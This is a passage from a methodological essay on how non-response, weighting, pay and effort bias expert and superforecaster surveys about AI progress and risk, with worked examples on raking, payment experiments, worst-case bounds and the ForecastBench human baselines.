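| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

The groups that answered most often also gave the highest probabilities of catastrophe, so the covariance between response rates and forecasts was positive. The average across all replies was 18%, but it would have been about 12% if each group had been weighted by the number of people invited. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences of the two most responsive groups, whose members knew who was writing to them, while many people in the other groups had probably never heard of either man. This familiarity,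 rather than greater concern about AI, may explain the higher response rates, but the bias in the average is the same either way.

Müller and Bostrom were more concerned that people within a group who found the whole subject misguided would not reply. Their letter asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* and a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, still refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

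To find out whether others felt the same way, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The two from the most-cited group gave dates for a 50% chance of such machines that were, on average, 25 years earlier than their group's median of 2050. The third person's date was later than the philosophy conference's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected such machines later, though they warned that the sample was very small.

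The follow-up, with only two replies, is too small to settle much. Even if 70% of the most-cited authors who had not responded expected a later date than the median, two chosen at random would both have expected an earlier one about one time in eleven. The two who replied after a personal email may also differ from the 25 who still did not reply. The follow-up covered dates but not the danger of AI, on which the four groups disagreed most.

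Later surveys tried to keep sceptics from refusing by hiding the topic. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The invitation left out the survey's content and goals, and the survey took only 12 minutes. Of the 1,634 people invited, 352 (21%) responded. The team used public information to compare respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin.

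This check was more thorough than most, and it rules out some simple problems, such as a sample made up mostly of students. But a trait can bias the average only if it is linked to both answering the survey and the forecast given. In the team's own data, citations, seniority and gender did not predict when people expected AI to outperform humans at every task, so a close match on those three is weak evidence that the respondents' forecasts were typical. Country of origin was a better test. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this in 30 years, and those from North America in 74, so having too many of either group would have shifted the result. Even so, people from the same region disagree widely, and those with one view could have answered more often than the rest. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that traits they had not measured could still have biased the survey.

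LEAP's respondents matched its invitees almost perfectly on gender and education, but the share with EA ties was twice as high among respondents as among invitees. An organiser who compared only the usual demographic traits would probably have declared the panel representative.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the largest survey so far in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, again with a deliberately vague description, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). They looked for signs of response bias in the survey as a whole and in some individual questions, and found none that would change the results much. But participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. If such people are also more likely to open a survey about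 AI, the covariance between taking part and the probability given is positive. The vague invitation should have weakened that link, although researchers who remembered the earlier surveys may have guessed the topic.

In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If people with that view were twice as likely to respond as others, the true share among the researchers contacted would be 23%. If they were half as likely, it would be 55%. LEAP's relative joining rates of 2.4 and 0.4 suggest that differences of this size can occur in practice, though LEAP takes far more time and did not hide its subject. The 38% figure could therefore be far from the true share, but in either case at least a substantial minority of AI researchers would take the possibility of disaster seriously.

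When a survey is repeated, organisers can also compare the earlier forecasts of people who accept the new invitation with those of people who ignore it. This requires linking people's answers across surveys. Murphy and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues, in a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2022, matched some of their respondents to the answers they had given in 2016. The comparison shows the earlier views of actual non-respondents, but only those who answered the earlier survey.

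Smaller recent surveys suggest how views differ between groups of potential respondents. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The whole sample averaged 3.13, but including only academics and industry staff would have raised that to about 3.3.

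Field recruited most of the safety researchers from a fellowship programme in which he took part, and partly for that reason he reports the three groups separately. This keeps a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the academics' figure. However, Field notes that academics interested in safety may have been more likely to respond than other academics, and reporting the groups separately doesn't correct for that.

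A talk at Harvard University in March 2026 illustrates how strong self-selection can be when people know what they are signing up for. Nate Soares, the president of an institute that works on AI risk, spoke about his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median attendee put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at around 50% before the talk. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5%.

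The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Harvard attendees answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal in between. Another Harvard question repeated the wording of a 2023 poll of American voters. In that poll, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 93% of the attendees before the talk. If self-selection explained the whole difference, people who agreed would have been nearly six times as likely to take part as people who did not. The real ratio is probably lower, since opinion may have shifted in three years and a Harvard audience is not a cross-section of voters.

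Kestin and Soares also found that attendees who already knew a lot about the arguments started with about the same estimates as those who knew little. An organiser who checked only that the sample included both newcomers and experts would have missed how concerned nearly all of them were.

### Refusing the premise or staying away for other reasons

Most discussions of non-response in AI surveys concern people like Dreyfus, who think the question is silly and don't answer it, which shifts the average towards people who find it sensible. How often this happens should depend on what the invitation says and what the questions assume. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT's call on the EA Forum, asked applicants at the outset for their views on existential risk, which may have put sceptics off. Most of LEAP's questions concern measurable things, such as electricity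 use or drug sales, and someone who thinks AI is overhyped can answer them by giving low numbers. This kind of refusal therefore probably distorts the XPT more than LEAP.

People who expect fast progress may stay away too. LEAP's low uptake among industry staff, especially employees of top labs, fits that idea. These staff may be too busy, their employers may discourage them from talking to outsiders, or they may know things they are not allowed to use. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panel members skip questions because they have inside information, and others in that position may have decided not to join.

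These absences would lower LEAP's forecasts if the missing people expect faster AI progress than those who took part. The leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. LEAP's average expert gave the "rapid" scenario for 2030, which resembles some of those predictions, only a 23% chance. If ordinary lab staff agree with their leaders, LEAP is missing some of the potential members who expect the fastest progress. However, the industry staff who did join, 20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, gave forecasts much like those of the other experts. That is some evidence against a large effect, but the employees who had the time and permission to take part may not be typical of their companies.

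Having too few lab staff could push forecasts of danger the other way. Field's industry respondents were somewhat more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, although there were only about 18 of them, not necessarily from leading labs. If lab staff share that view, a panel with too few of them will look more worried about catastrophe. Having too many people with EA ties has the same effect. On forecasts of progress, the two imbalances would probably have opposite effects, so an organiser has to check for bias separately on each kind of question.

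Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Müller and Bostrom's follow-up failed mainly because three replies are too few. With 50 replies from randomly chosen non-respondents, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about ±14 percentage points, small enough to detect a large difference in views. At their response rate of 3 in 28, that would mean contacting about 470 people. Far fewer might be enough if the survey asked a single question and paid generously for an answer.

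Payment can also be used to test for this difference. Before their main survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly chose about 1,000 people to be offered $50 and another 1,000 to be offered nothing, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Because the offers were random, both groups began with about the same mix of views. If the people who responded only because of the money were more sceptical than those who would have responded anyway, the paid group's average answer would be more sceptical. With a few hundred responses in all, this comparison could detect only a large difference, and it would not measure the views of people who decline even when offered payment.

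Organisers could also use views people have already made public. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anyone with a list of invitees could check which of them had signed, then compare how often signatories and other invitees agreed to take part. This measure would be imperfect too, since many risk-concerned people never signed, but it reflects what people think about the danger of AI, whereas EA ties may only show who once funded their employer. Identifying committed sceptics would take more work because they have no single statement to sign. Staff would have to read invitees' articles and interviews, preferably without knowing who had joined the panel.

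## Correcting for the people who did not take part

Organisers can give more weight to participants from groups they know are underrepresented on a panel. LEAP's staff did this by raking, the usual method in opinion polling, which adjusts participants' weights until the sample matches known totals on several traits at once. Raking works only with traits that staff can observe in people who never replied. To learn whether those people would have given different forecasts, organisers need other methods, such as randomly varying the payment they offer.

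### How raking works

To correct for a single trait, each respondent's weight is their group's share of invitees divided by its share of respondents. About 14% of LEAP's invitees had EA ties, compared with 28% of respondents, so each respondent with EA ties would get a weight of 0.14/0.28 = 0.5, and everyone else 0.86/0.72 = 1.19. Experts with EA ties would then make up 14% of the weighted average.

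LEAP also had too few employees of top AI labs, who were 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. Some people both work at these labs and have EA ties, so correcting one group's share changes the other's. Raking corrects the two shares in turn, several times. The table shows raking applied to 100 respondents with LEAP's shares, assuming for illustration that four of the eight lab employees also have EA ties. The first four columns give the total weight of each kind of respondent.

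| | EA ties and top lab | EA ties only | Top lab only | Neither | EA share | Lab share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 4 | 24 | 4 | 68 | 28% | 8% |
| First pass, EA ties | 2.0 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 81.2 | 14% | 6.8% |
| First pass, top lab | 5.3 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 71.4 | 15.9% | 18% |
| Second pass, EA ties | 4.7 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 73.0 | 14% | 17.7% |
| Second pass, top lab | 4.8 | 9.3 | 13.2 | 72.7 | 14.1% | 18% |

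Correcting for EA ties halves the weight of four lab employees, which moves the lab share further from its target. The next step multiplies every lab employee's weight by 18/6.8, or about 2.7, which raises the EA share again. The corrections are small by the second pass, and a third pass brings both shares to within 0.01 percentage points of their targets.

The four lab employees without EA ties now count as 3.3 people each, so an unusual forecast from one of them moves the average much more than before. Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

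effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Here the effective sample size is about 76, so weighting has reduced precision as much as losing 24 of the 100 respondents would. Pollsters often limit this loss by capping extreme weights. Pew Research Center caps them at the 1st and 99th percentiles in a large survey of American adults (*2026 NPORS Methodology Statement*, 2026). After capping, the weighted sample usually no longer matches its targets exactly.

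### What LEAP's weights changed

Murphy and colleagues used raking to weight the experts' answers by EA ties, top-lab employment, age, gender, education, continent and years of experience. They also gave each of the four groups of experts a quarter of the total weight, although industry staff made up about a third of the initial lists. LEAP's weighted results therefore describe an average across the four groups more than the typical invitee.

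Among those who answered the first survey, the weights cut the EA share to 12% and doubled the lab share to 16%, both slightly below their targets. The average age rose from 37 to 40, matching the invitees. The share with a postgraduate degree rose from 77% to 79%, further from the target of 75%.

Weighting hardly changed the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians on every question and divided each difference by the standard deviation of the forecasts. In all three survey rounds, the typical shift among experts was zero, and at least half of the shifts were smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The largest was 0.38 standard deviations, on a question about AI in science. If the standard deviation on a question were 20 percentage points, a shift of that size would be almost eight points.

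There may be so many zeros partly because forecasters like round numbers. If a third of the panel answers "20%", the median can stay at exactly 20% despite fairly large changes in the weights.

The weights have less effect on the comparison between experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues did not weight the superforecasters, which is reasonable when nearly everyone invited took part. They also used unweighted data to test whether groups differed. When LEAP reports a significant disagreement between experts and superforecasters, experts with EA ties therefore made up their full 28% of the expert sample in that test.

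Researchers who compare accuracy could avoid this mismatch by applying the weights to each expert's Brier score. They could estimate the margin of error of the weighted gap by randomly resampling the participants many times, raking each resample afresh and measuring how much the gap varies.

### When the weights match and the bias remains

Weighting relies on an assumption about each "cell", meaning all the people who share a combination of traits, such as women under 45 with EA ties who work at a think tank. Within a cell, those who joined and those who did not must hold the same views on average. (Raking also matches only the total for each trait, so the cells themselves can still be the wrong size.)

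To see what happens when the assumption fails, imagine 1,000 invitees, 140 of whom have EA ties. Invitees who use AI tools every day would give a milestone a 60% chance, while the rest would give it 20%. Half of the invitees with EA ties are daily users, compared with a quarter of those without. In both groups, daily users are three times as likely to join as other invitees.

| | Invitees | Invitees' average forecast | Respondents | Respondents' average forecast |
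|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties | 140 | 40% | 28 | 50% |
| No EA ties | 860 | 30% | 72 | 40% |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,000 | 31.4% | 100 | 42.8% |
| Everyone, weighted | | | | 41.4% |

The weighted sample has the right share of people with EA ties, but its average is still ten points too high. Adding age or gender to the weights would help only if daily users differed from other people in those traits. The staff could fix the problem by weighting on daily use, but they can't look that up for people who never answered.

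The example also shows that LEAP's small shifts cannot rule out harm from non-response. Weighting moved the example panel's result by only 1.4 points. A small shift means that the weighted traits have little to do with the forecasts, or that their effects cancel. It is not evidence about traits that the organisers could not weight on.

Researchers can seldom check how much bias remains, but Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could in *Selection in Surveys*. In spring 2020 Norway's statistics agency surveyed a random sample of adults about the effects of the country's first lockdown, and it could look up the jobs and earnings of everyone it invited. Just under half took part. In the group offered the largest reward, the survey overstated the share of people who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points, when the true share was 9.1%. Weighting for age, gender, immigration status and schooling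 increased the error to 4.6 points.

### Randomising the payment

The Norwegian agency also varied its reward at random, as Grace and colleagues later did with AI researchers. It offered people a chance of between 0% and 10% of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed the survey. The groups with better chances reported more damage from the lockdown, which revealed the bias without official records.

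From such differences, researchers can work out the average answer of the reluctant joiners, people who take part only when the offer is good enough. Assume that nobody is put off by a better offer. Then the group with the better offer contains the same kinds of people as the other group, plus the reluctant joiners, whose average is

(high uptake × high-offer average − low uptake × low-offer average) / (high uptake − low uptake).

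Suppose an organiser sends 2,000 experts an ordinary offer and another 2,000 a generous one. The ordinary offer recruits 5%, whose forecasts average 40%, and the generous offer recruits 10%, whose forecasts average 32%. The people who would join only for the generous offer must average (10 × 32 − 5 × 40)/5 = 24%, 16 points below those who would join for either. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on that 24% is about ±9 points. The test therefore needs a list of roughly LEAP's size and an offer good enough to persuade many more people to take part, but the best rewards in Norway raised uptake only from 45.7% to 51.6%.

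Even so, about 32% of the reluctant Norwegians (with a margin of error of about 20 points) had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with 3.4% of those who took part without a reward. Dutz and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in age, gender, immigration status or schooling, so weighting by those traits could not have revealed the problem.

Paying people more to take part can make some results worse, as it did in Norway. Participants who were offered nothing had earned about $570 a month more before the lockdown than the population as a whole, and those offered the best rewards had earned about $930 more. The rewards had attracted people who were even less like the remaining non-participants than those who took part without a reward.

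Reminder emails changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who see an invitation and decline it from people who never see it. An AI forecasting panel probably loses experts in both ways. One professor might decide that the fee isn't worth her time, while another never sees the email because an assistant deletes it. Paying more could recruit the first professor, but her forecasts may be a poor guide to the second's.

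Surveys of academics show that the method is practical even when uptake is as low as LEAP's. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) describes a survey of researchers that randomised reminders and incentives, such as a gift-card lottery and a vote on which charities would receive a donation. About 1.9% completed it with no incentives or reminders, and 4.5% with all of them. Reminders had a much larger effect than incentives.

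*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses the same survey. Of the 131,672 people emailed, 4,388 completed it, and their grant and publication records looked much like those of nonrespondents. The research team still corrected for selection, because people with similar CVs can hold different opinions. The team used the random offers to help estimate each person's chance of responding, then tested whether answers varied with that chance.

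An organiser who did not randomise anything can compare early and late respondents instead. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes extrapolating the difference between them to people who never respond. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs and colleagues, 2026) also treats non-respondents as more extreme versions of reluctant respondents. In a survey of about 3,000 people, its correction made little difference to some questions but suggested that the population was less satisfied with life than the respondents were.

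LEAP could easily make this comparison because it has the date each expert joined. But the Norwegian results are a reason for caution, since people who respond only after a third reminder may differ from prompt respondents in one direction, and people who never respond may differ from them in the opposite direction.

### Worst-case bounds

Organisers can also calculate how wrong their average could be without assuming anything about the missing people. A probability forecast must lie between 0% and 100%. If 7% of the invited experts take part and their average forecast is 40%, they contribute 0.07 × 40 = 2.8 points to the average for everyone invited. The other 93% could contribute between 0 and 93 points, so the average for everyone invited lies between 2.8% and 95.8%.

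The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of people who are missing. For superforecasters with 90% uptake and the same average of 40%, the bounds are 36% and 46%. Brier scores also lie between 0 and 1, so the same calculation applies to accuracy. With 7% uptake among the experts, we can't establish whether the whole list of experts is more accurate than the superforecasters without making assumptions about the experts who did not take part.

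LEAP's median forecasts are no better. When more than half of a group's forecasts are missing, the median for the whole group could be anything from 0% to 100%. By contrast, only 7 of the 67 invited superforecasters' forecasts are missing, so the median for all 67 must lie between the 27th and 34th lowest of the 60 that LEAP received.

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about the people who did not take part, but they are often too wide to be useful. In Norway, the bounds on employment before the lockdown were 30% and 83%, and the true figure was 57%. An organiser can narrow the bounds by adding an assumption and stating it openly. For example, if the experts who stayed away differ from those who joined by at most 15 points on average, the range of 2.8% to 95.8% shrinks to about 26% to 54%.

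It may be more helpful to ask how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the participating experts average 40% and superforecasters average 30%. The ten-point gap would vanish if the experts who stayed away averaged about 29%. Readers can then judge whether an 11-point difference between willing and unwilling experts is plausible. It would be if the reluctant joiners in a payment experiment averaged 24%, as in the example above.

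### Comparing LEAP with a second panel

Another check is to recruit a second panel and ask it the same questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues come close to this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI industry staff, policy specialists, superforecasters and the public about AI and the US economy. They contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey and 121 met the inclusion criteria. They also approached 54 superforecasters, of whom 38 took part. LEAP gave its own members a shortened version of the survey in February and March 2026.

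The table shows each group's median probability that AI progress by 2030 will best fit a "rapid" scenario and its median forecast of yearly US economic growth up to 2030.

| Group | Rapid progress, economists' study | Rapid progress, LEAP | Growth, economists' study | Growth, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 15% | 23% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
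| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The two panels agree almost perfectly on growth, but they were far from independently recruited. The Forecasting Research Institute was behind both projects, which shared some researchers and their main funder, Open Philanthropy. Staff drew up the lists in nearly the same way, using the same panel of prominent economists, rankings of AI models and directories of think tanks. They did keep some people apart by skipping every third name below the ten most-cited authors on the economics of AI, because another project was inviting those people. But an economist who distrusts surveys about AI, or who never opens emails from the institute, would probably be missing from both panels.

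The answers weren't fully independent either. Before giving a probability for rapid progress, participants in the economists' study read that a large expert panel, evidently LEAP, had given an average forecast of about 22% in June 2025. They also saw a graph of past economic growth, which had recently averaged 2.4% a year. Two quite different groups could both settle on 2.5% from that starting point.

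Agreement between the panels is still some evidence that the growth forecast does not depend on the quirks of one project. LEAP's experts answer short surveys every month, while the other survey took about eight hours. The economists in the other study leaned towards Europe, which supplied 60% of participants but 41% of the people on the lists, whereas LEAP's experts leaned slightly towards North America. Neither difference seems to have affected the growth forecast. But agreement can't rule out a bias that both panels share. In the made-up example of the daily AI users, a second panel recruited in the same way would again average about 43%, although the true figure was 31%.

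The disagreement about rapid progress is harder to interpret. LEAP's economists thought it twice as likely as the other economists did, even though both groups came from similar lists. Karger and colleagues suggest that this could be due to the makeup of the samples or the later date of LEAP's survey. The superforecasters' median also rose, from 10% to 15%, and because superforecasters are a small community, the same people may well have joined both projects. Timing, or some difference between the surveys, therefore probably explains at least part of the economists' gap. The public's forecast hardly changed, but the public may pay less attention to new AI systems.

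Weighting also changed the results more in the economists' study than in LEAP. Karger and colleagues weighted only the economists, and only by experience and continent. Weighting left the median growth forecast at 2.5%, but it lowered the share of adults whom the economists expected to be working or looking for work in 2050, if AI progress is rapid, from 58% to 55%. The largest weight was 13 times the smallest, so a few experienced economists had a lot of influence on that result.

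A university or polling firm with no connection to LEAP could run a more convincing check. It could draw a new sample from LEAP's initial lists, leave AI out of the invitation, and ask a few of the same questions in the same month, without showing anyone LEAP's answers.

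## Setting pay and measuring the time each group spends

The accuracy gap between the two groups could mislead readers if one group worked harder on its forecasts, even if both represented their populations perfectly. Organisers influence effort through the fees and prizes they offer and the time they ask for, and they often set different terms for experts, superforecasters and the public.

### Pay and time in LEAP

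LEAP pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of about twelve surveys. It pays members of the public $8 a survey, the usual rate on the platform where its staff recruited them. The fees and times in the table come from Murphy and colleagues, and the last column divides the fee by the time.

| Group | Fee per survey | Median time | Implied hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
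| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

(Murphy and colleagues put the public's pay at $13.71 an hour, which would correspond to a survey of 35 minutes.)

The superforecasters earned half as much per survey as the experts and worked twice as long, so the fee is a poor guide to effort. The hourly rate is also a poor guide, because the fee is fixed and working longer lowers the rate. LEAP's staff tell participants to expect a survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. The median expert took slightly longer than that, while the median superforecaster took more than twice as long. The superforecasters may have worked longer because they hoped to win a prize, or because that is how they usually approach forecasting questions.

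Forty-four minutes was not much time for the experts to answer the first survey's six questions. One question asked what score the best AI system would reach on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Participants had to give a median, a lower and an upper forecast for each of three dates, which meant nine numbers, plus a written explanation. If they divided their time equally among the questions, an expert would have had about seven minutes for this one, and a superforecaster working for 90 minutes would have had 15.

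The real difference could be larger or smaller, because the survey software pauses its timer whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster both spend two hours on a survey. If the expert writes from memory and the superforecaster spends half the time reading articles in another window, the software will record 120 minutes for the expert and 60 for the superforecaster. Murphy and colleagues therefore treat the recorded times as a probable lower bound, but it is unclear which group the timer undercounts more.

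Superforecasters are used to searching for base rates and news, which would make their true total even higher, but specialists may also stop to check a recent paper.

Superforecasters also wrote longer explanations than experts, which is consistent with the recorded times. Among superforecasters' explanations, 47% ran to more than 100 words and 23% to more than 200, compared with 25% and 8% of experts' explanations. Length is only a rough sign of effort, since a specialist can sometimes state the decisive fact in one line. LEAP also awards prizes for the best explanations in each survey, so some people may write at length to win one. It keeps the judging criteria secret to stop participants from gaming them.

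LEAP's staff removed participants who made almost no effort, which they defined as averaging less than 15 minutes a survey and writing fewer than ten words per explanation. They required both conditions because some panel members skip questions on which they have inside information, and so finish quickly for a good reason. The rule removed two experts and 35 members of the public, or 0.5% and 2.5% of those groups. It excludes people who click through a survey but not someone who spends 16 minutes on six questions.

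Careless answers could also explain why the public expects less AI progress than the experts do. Murphy and colleagues tested this by checking whether members of the public who had been more accurate in earlier studies expected faster or slower progress. They found no consistent pattern, and the correlations were weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. This is some evidence against carelessness as the explanation, although past accuracy doesn't directly measure how hard someone worked on LEAP.

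### Pay and time in the XPT

The XPT's organisers advertised payments of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. They also offered ten prizes of $2,000 to people who filled in the application survey, with better odds for more accurate answers. A participant who worked only the minimum hours would have earned $42 to $56 an hour at the bottom of the pay range and $208 to $278 at the top, though people at the top presumably did more than the minimum. Clancy (2024) writes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

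It is unclear whether experts and superforecasters received the same base pay, since the advertisement was aimed at people who had studied existential risk. Clancy, and Karger in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, describe the rewards for accuracy without distinguishing between the groups, which suggests that these rewards were the same for both. But even on the same scale, the groups' pay would have differed, because payments rose with engagement and more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

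The organisers set aside part of their grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts. A bonus so far in the future is a weak incentive. Someone who values money 10% less for each year of delay would, in 2022, value a $1,000 bonus paid in 2030 at about $430.

Participants had even less reason to work hard on the questions about extinction. Karger explained that reciprocal scoring, the method used for these questions, rewarded only people's predictions of what others would say. The tournament's report mainly uses participants' own forecasts, so comparisons of the two groups' medians for extinction from AI rest mostly on forecasts that earned nobody a bonus. Participants also had incentives to share their best arguments, as Karger and colleagues note, so some of their hours went into persuading other people.

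Karger read the discussions as they happened and saw good work from every group, but poor work from some participants at some times. He found some discussions excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He also said that critics can accuse any study of asking for too little thought, and that the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these risks had.

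In the institute's later eight-week project on AI risk, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant about 30. All the project's superforecasters were sceptics, so they again seem to have worked longer than the experts.

### Whether effort and incentives improve accuracy

These differences matter only if extra work leads to better forecasts. In 2015 Mellers and her colleagues reported that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts than the others. According to *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), which analyses 166 of the project's questions, forecasters typically made only one forecast per question. The average was 1.8, and the highest number from one person on one question was 131. The project's rewards did not depend on accuracy, apart from a place on a leaderboard of the top 20 scores.

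The link between time and accuracy may mean that deliberation improves forecasts, or that conscientious people both spend more time and forecast better for other reasons, such as reading the news more carefully all year. Success might also cause effort, since people who rank high on the leaderboard have a good reason to keep participating. The project's researchers randomly assigned training and teamwork and found that both improved accuracy, but they let forecasters choose how much time to spend.

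A correlation between time and accuracy can also make effort look harmful. If people spend longer on the questions they find hardest, their slowest forecasts will tend to be their worst, even if every extra minute helped. Researchers who simply compared LEAP's recorded times with its scores would face both problems.

Random or otherwise controlled assignment avoids differences between groups caused by self-selection. Karger described an experiment in which he and his colleagues placed 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. One group received no reward for accuracy, another was paid under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

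Because the researchers in this study decided who could earn a reward, the result is much better evidence of cause and effect than the Good Judgment correlations. But it concerns rewards, not time. People with a bonus at stake may work longer, concentrate better, or stop using the survey to express hopes and fears. The participants were also members of the public, and a bonus that motivates them may mean little to a well-paid engineer at an AI company, while a superforecaster may work hard without one.

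Prizes can also make forecasts worse. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and there is one prize for the best Brier score. If they all report 70%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the draw. If one reports 80% instead, she wins outright if the event happens, so by her own estimate she has a 70% chance of winning. By the formula given earlier, exaggerating worsens her expected score by only (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts in this way. Organisers can avoid the problem by paying everyone in proportion to their score, so that an improvement of a given size always earns the same amount.

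For very unlikely events, extra thought may not help. Karger said of such forecasts that "we actually don't even know if off-the-cuff is better than thinking hard". He also doubted that more time would have brought the two sides of the AI-risk project together, since there was no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours. But more time could have made one side's forecasts much more accurate even if the other side didn't change its forecasts and the two still disagreed.

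### ForecastBench's human baselines

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well AI systems forecast, using questions that range from prediction markets to economic and conflict data. To provide a human standard, the researchers asked members of the public and superforecasters to forecast questions from the same set of 200, under very different conditions.

| | Public | Superforecasters |
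|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 39 |
| Pay | $5 plus $10 | $1,000 plus bonuses |
| Time | One-hour survey | Nine days |
| Questions assigned to each person | 20 | 20 |
| Discussion with other forecasters | None | From about halfway |
| Average responses per question | 49 | 8 |
| Brier score of the group's median forecast | 0.121 | 0.096 |

Members of the public had about three minutes for each question, and many questions required a separate probability for each of eight dates. The superforecasters had days to do research, then saw one another's forecasts and reasons and could revise their own. The 39 superforecasters gave an average of eight responses to each of 200 questions, which works out to about 41 questions per person, twice the number the organisers required.

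The superforecasters' lead of 0.025 therefore combines the effects of skill, time, pay and teamwork. This is defensible for a test of AI systems, since the developers wanted a demanding human standard and the superforecasters' conditions helped provide one. But the lead doesn't show how much better a superforecaster would do than an ordinary person given the same amount of time.

One difference favoured the public. Averaging more forecasts cancels more of the individual errors. If forecasts within a group vary around the group's long-run average with a standard deviation of *s*, averaging *n* of them adds an expected penalty of

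*s*² / *n*

to the Brier score. With a made-up *s* of 20 percentage points, the penalty would be 0.04/8 = 0.005 for the superforecasters and 0.04/49 = 0.0008 for the public. The superforecasters would have gained about 0.004 from having as many responses per question as the public. (The formula is for means, but medians behave in a similar way.)

The measured gap between groups also depends on how researchers combine the forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes an AI forecasting system, reuses the same human surveys but reports slightly different scores. When its developers used each group's median forecast instead of its mean, the superforecasters improved only from 0.112 to 0.111, while the public improved from 0.159 to 0.145. The gap shrank from 0.046 to 0.034. Medians ignore how extreme the outlying answers are, so they probably hide some of the damage that hurried or careless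 participants do. A researcher who wants to know how much effort matters should report both the mean and the median.

People now use these baselines to judge AI. The AIA Forecaster was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median, according to its developers. The public's median initially ranked second on ForecastBench but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. An AI system that outranks "the public" there has beaten the median of about 49 people who spent a few minutes on each question. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show how well the same people would do if given nine days and $1,000.

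### How much of a gap the extra time could explain

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling of the time spent on a LEAP survey lowers a person's Brier score by 0.01. The part of the gap between two groups that comes from time is then

0.01 × log₂(longer time / shorter time).

The superforecasters' 90 minutes are 2.05 times the experts' 44, or 1.03 doublings, so the extra time improves their accuracy by about 0.010. That would explain a third of a 0.03 lead over the experts, or all of a 0.01 lead. If the two groups tied, the experts would have been ahead by 0.01 with equal time.

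Time spent away from the survey page could change the answer. If the superforecasters spent three hours on each survey and the experts' 44 minutes were complete, the difference would be two doublings, worth 0.02. The answer also depends on the invented figure of 0.01 per doubling, which nobody has measured for AI questions. It may be close to zero for questions that depend on a surprise no amount of reading would reveal.

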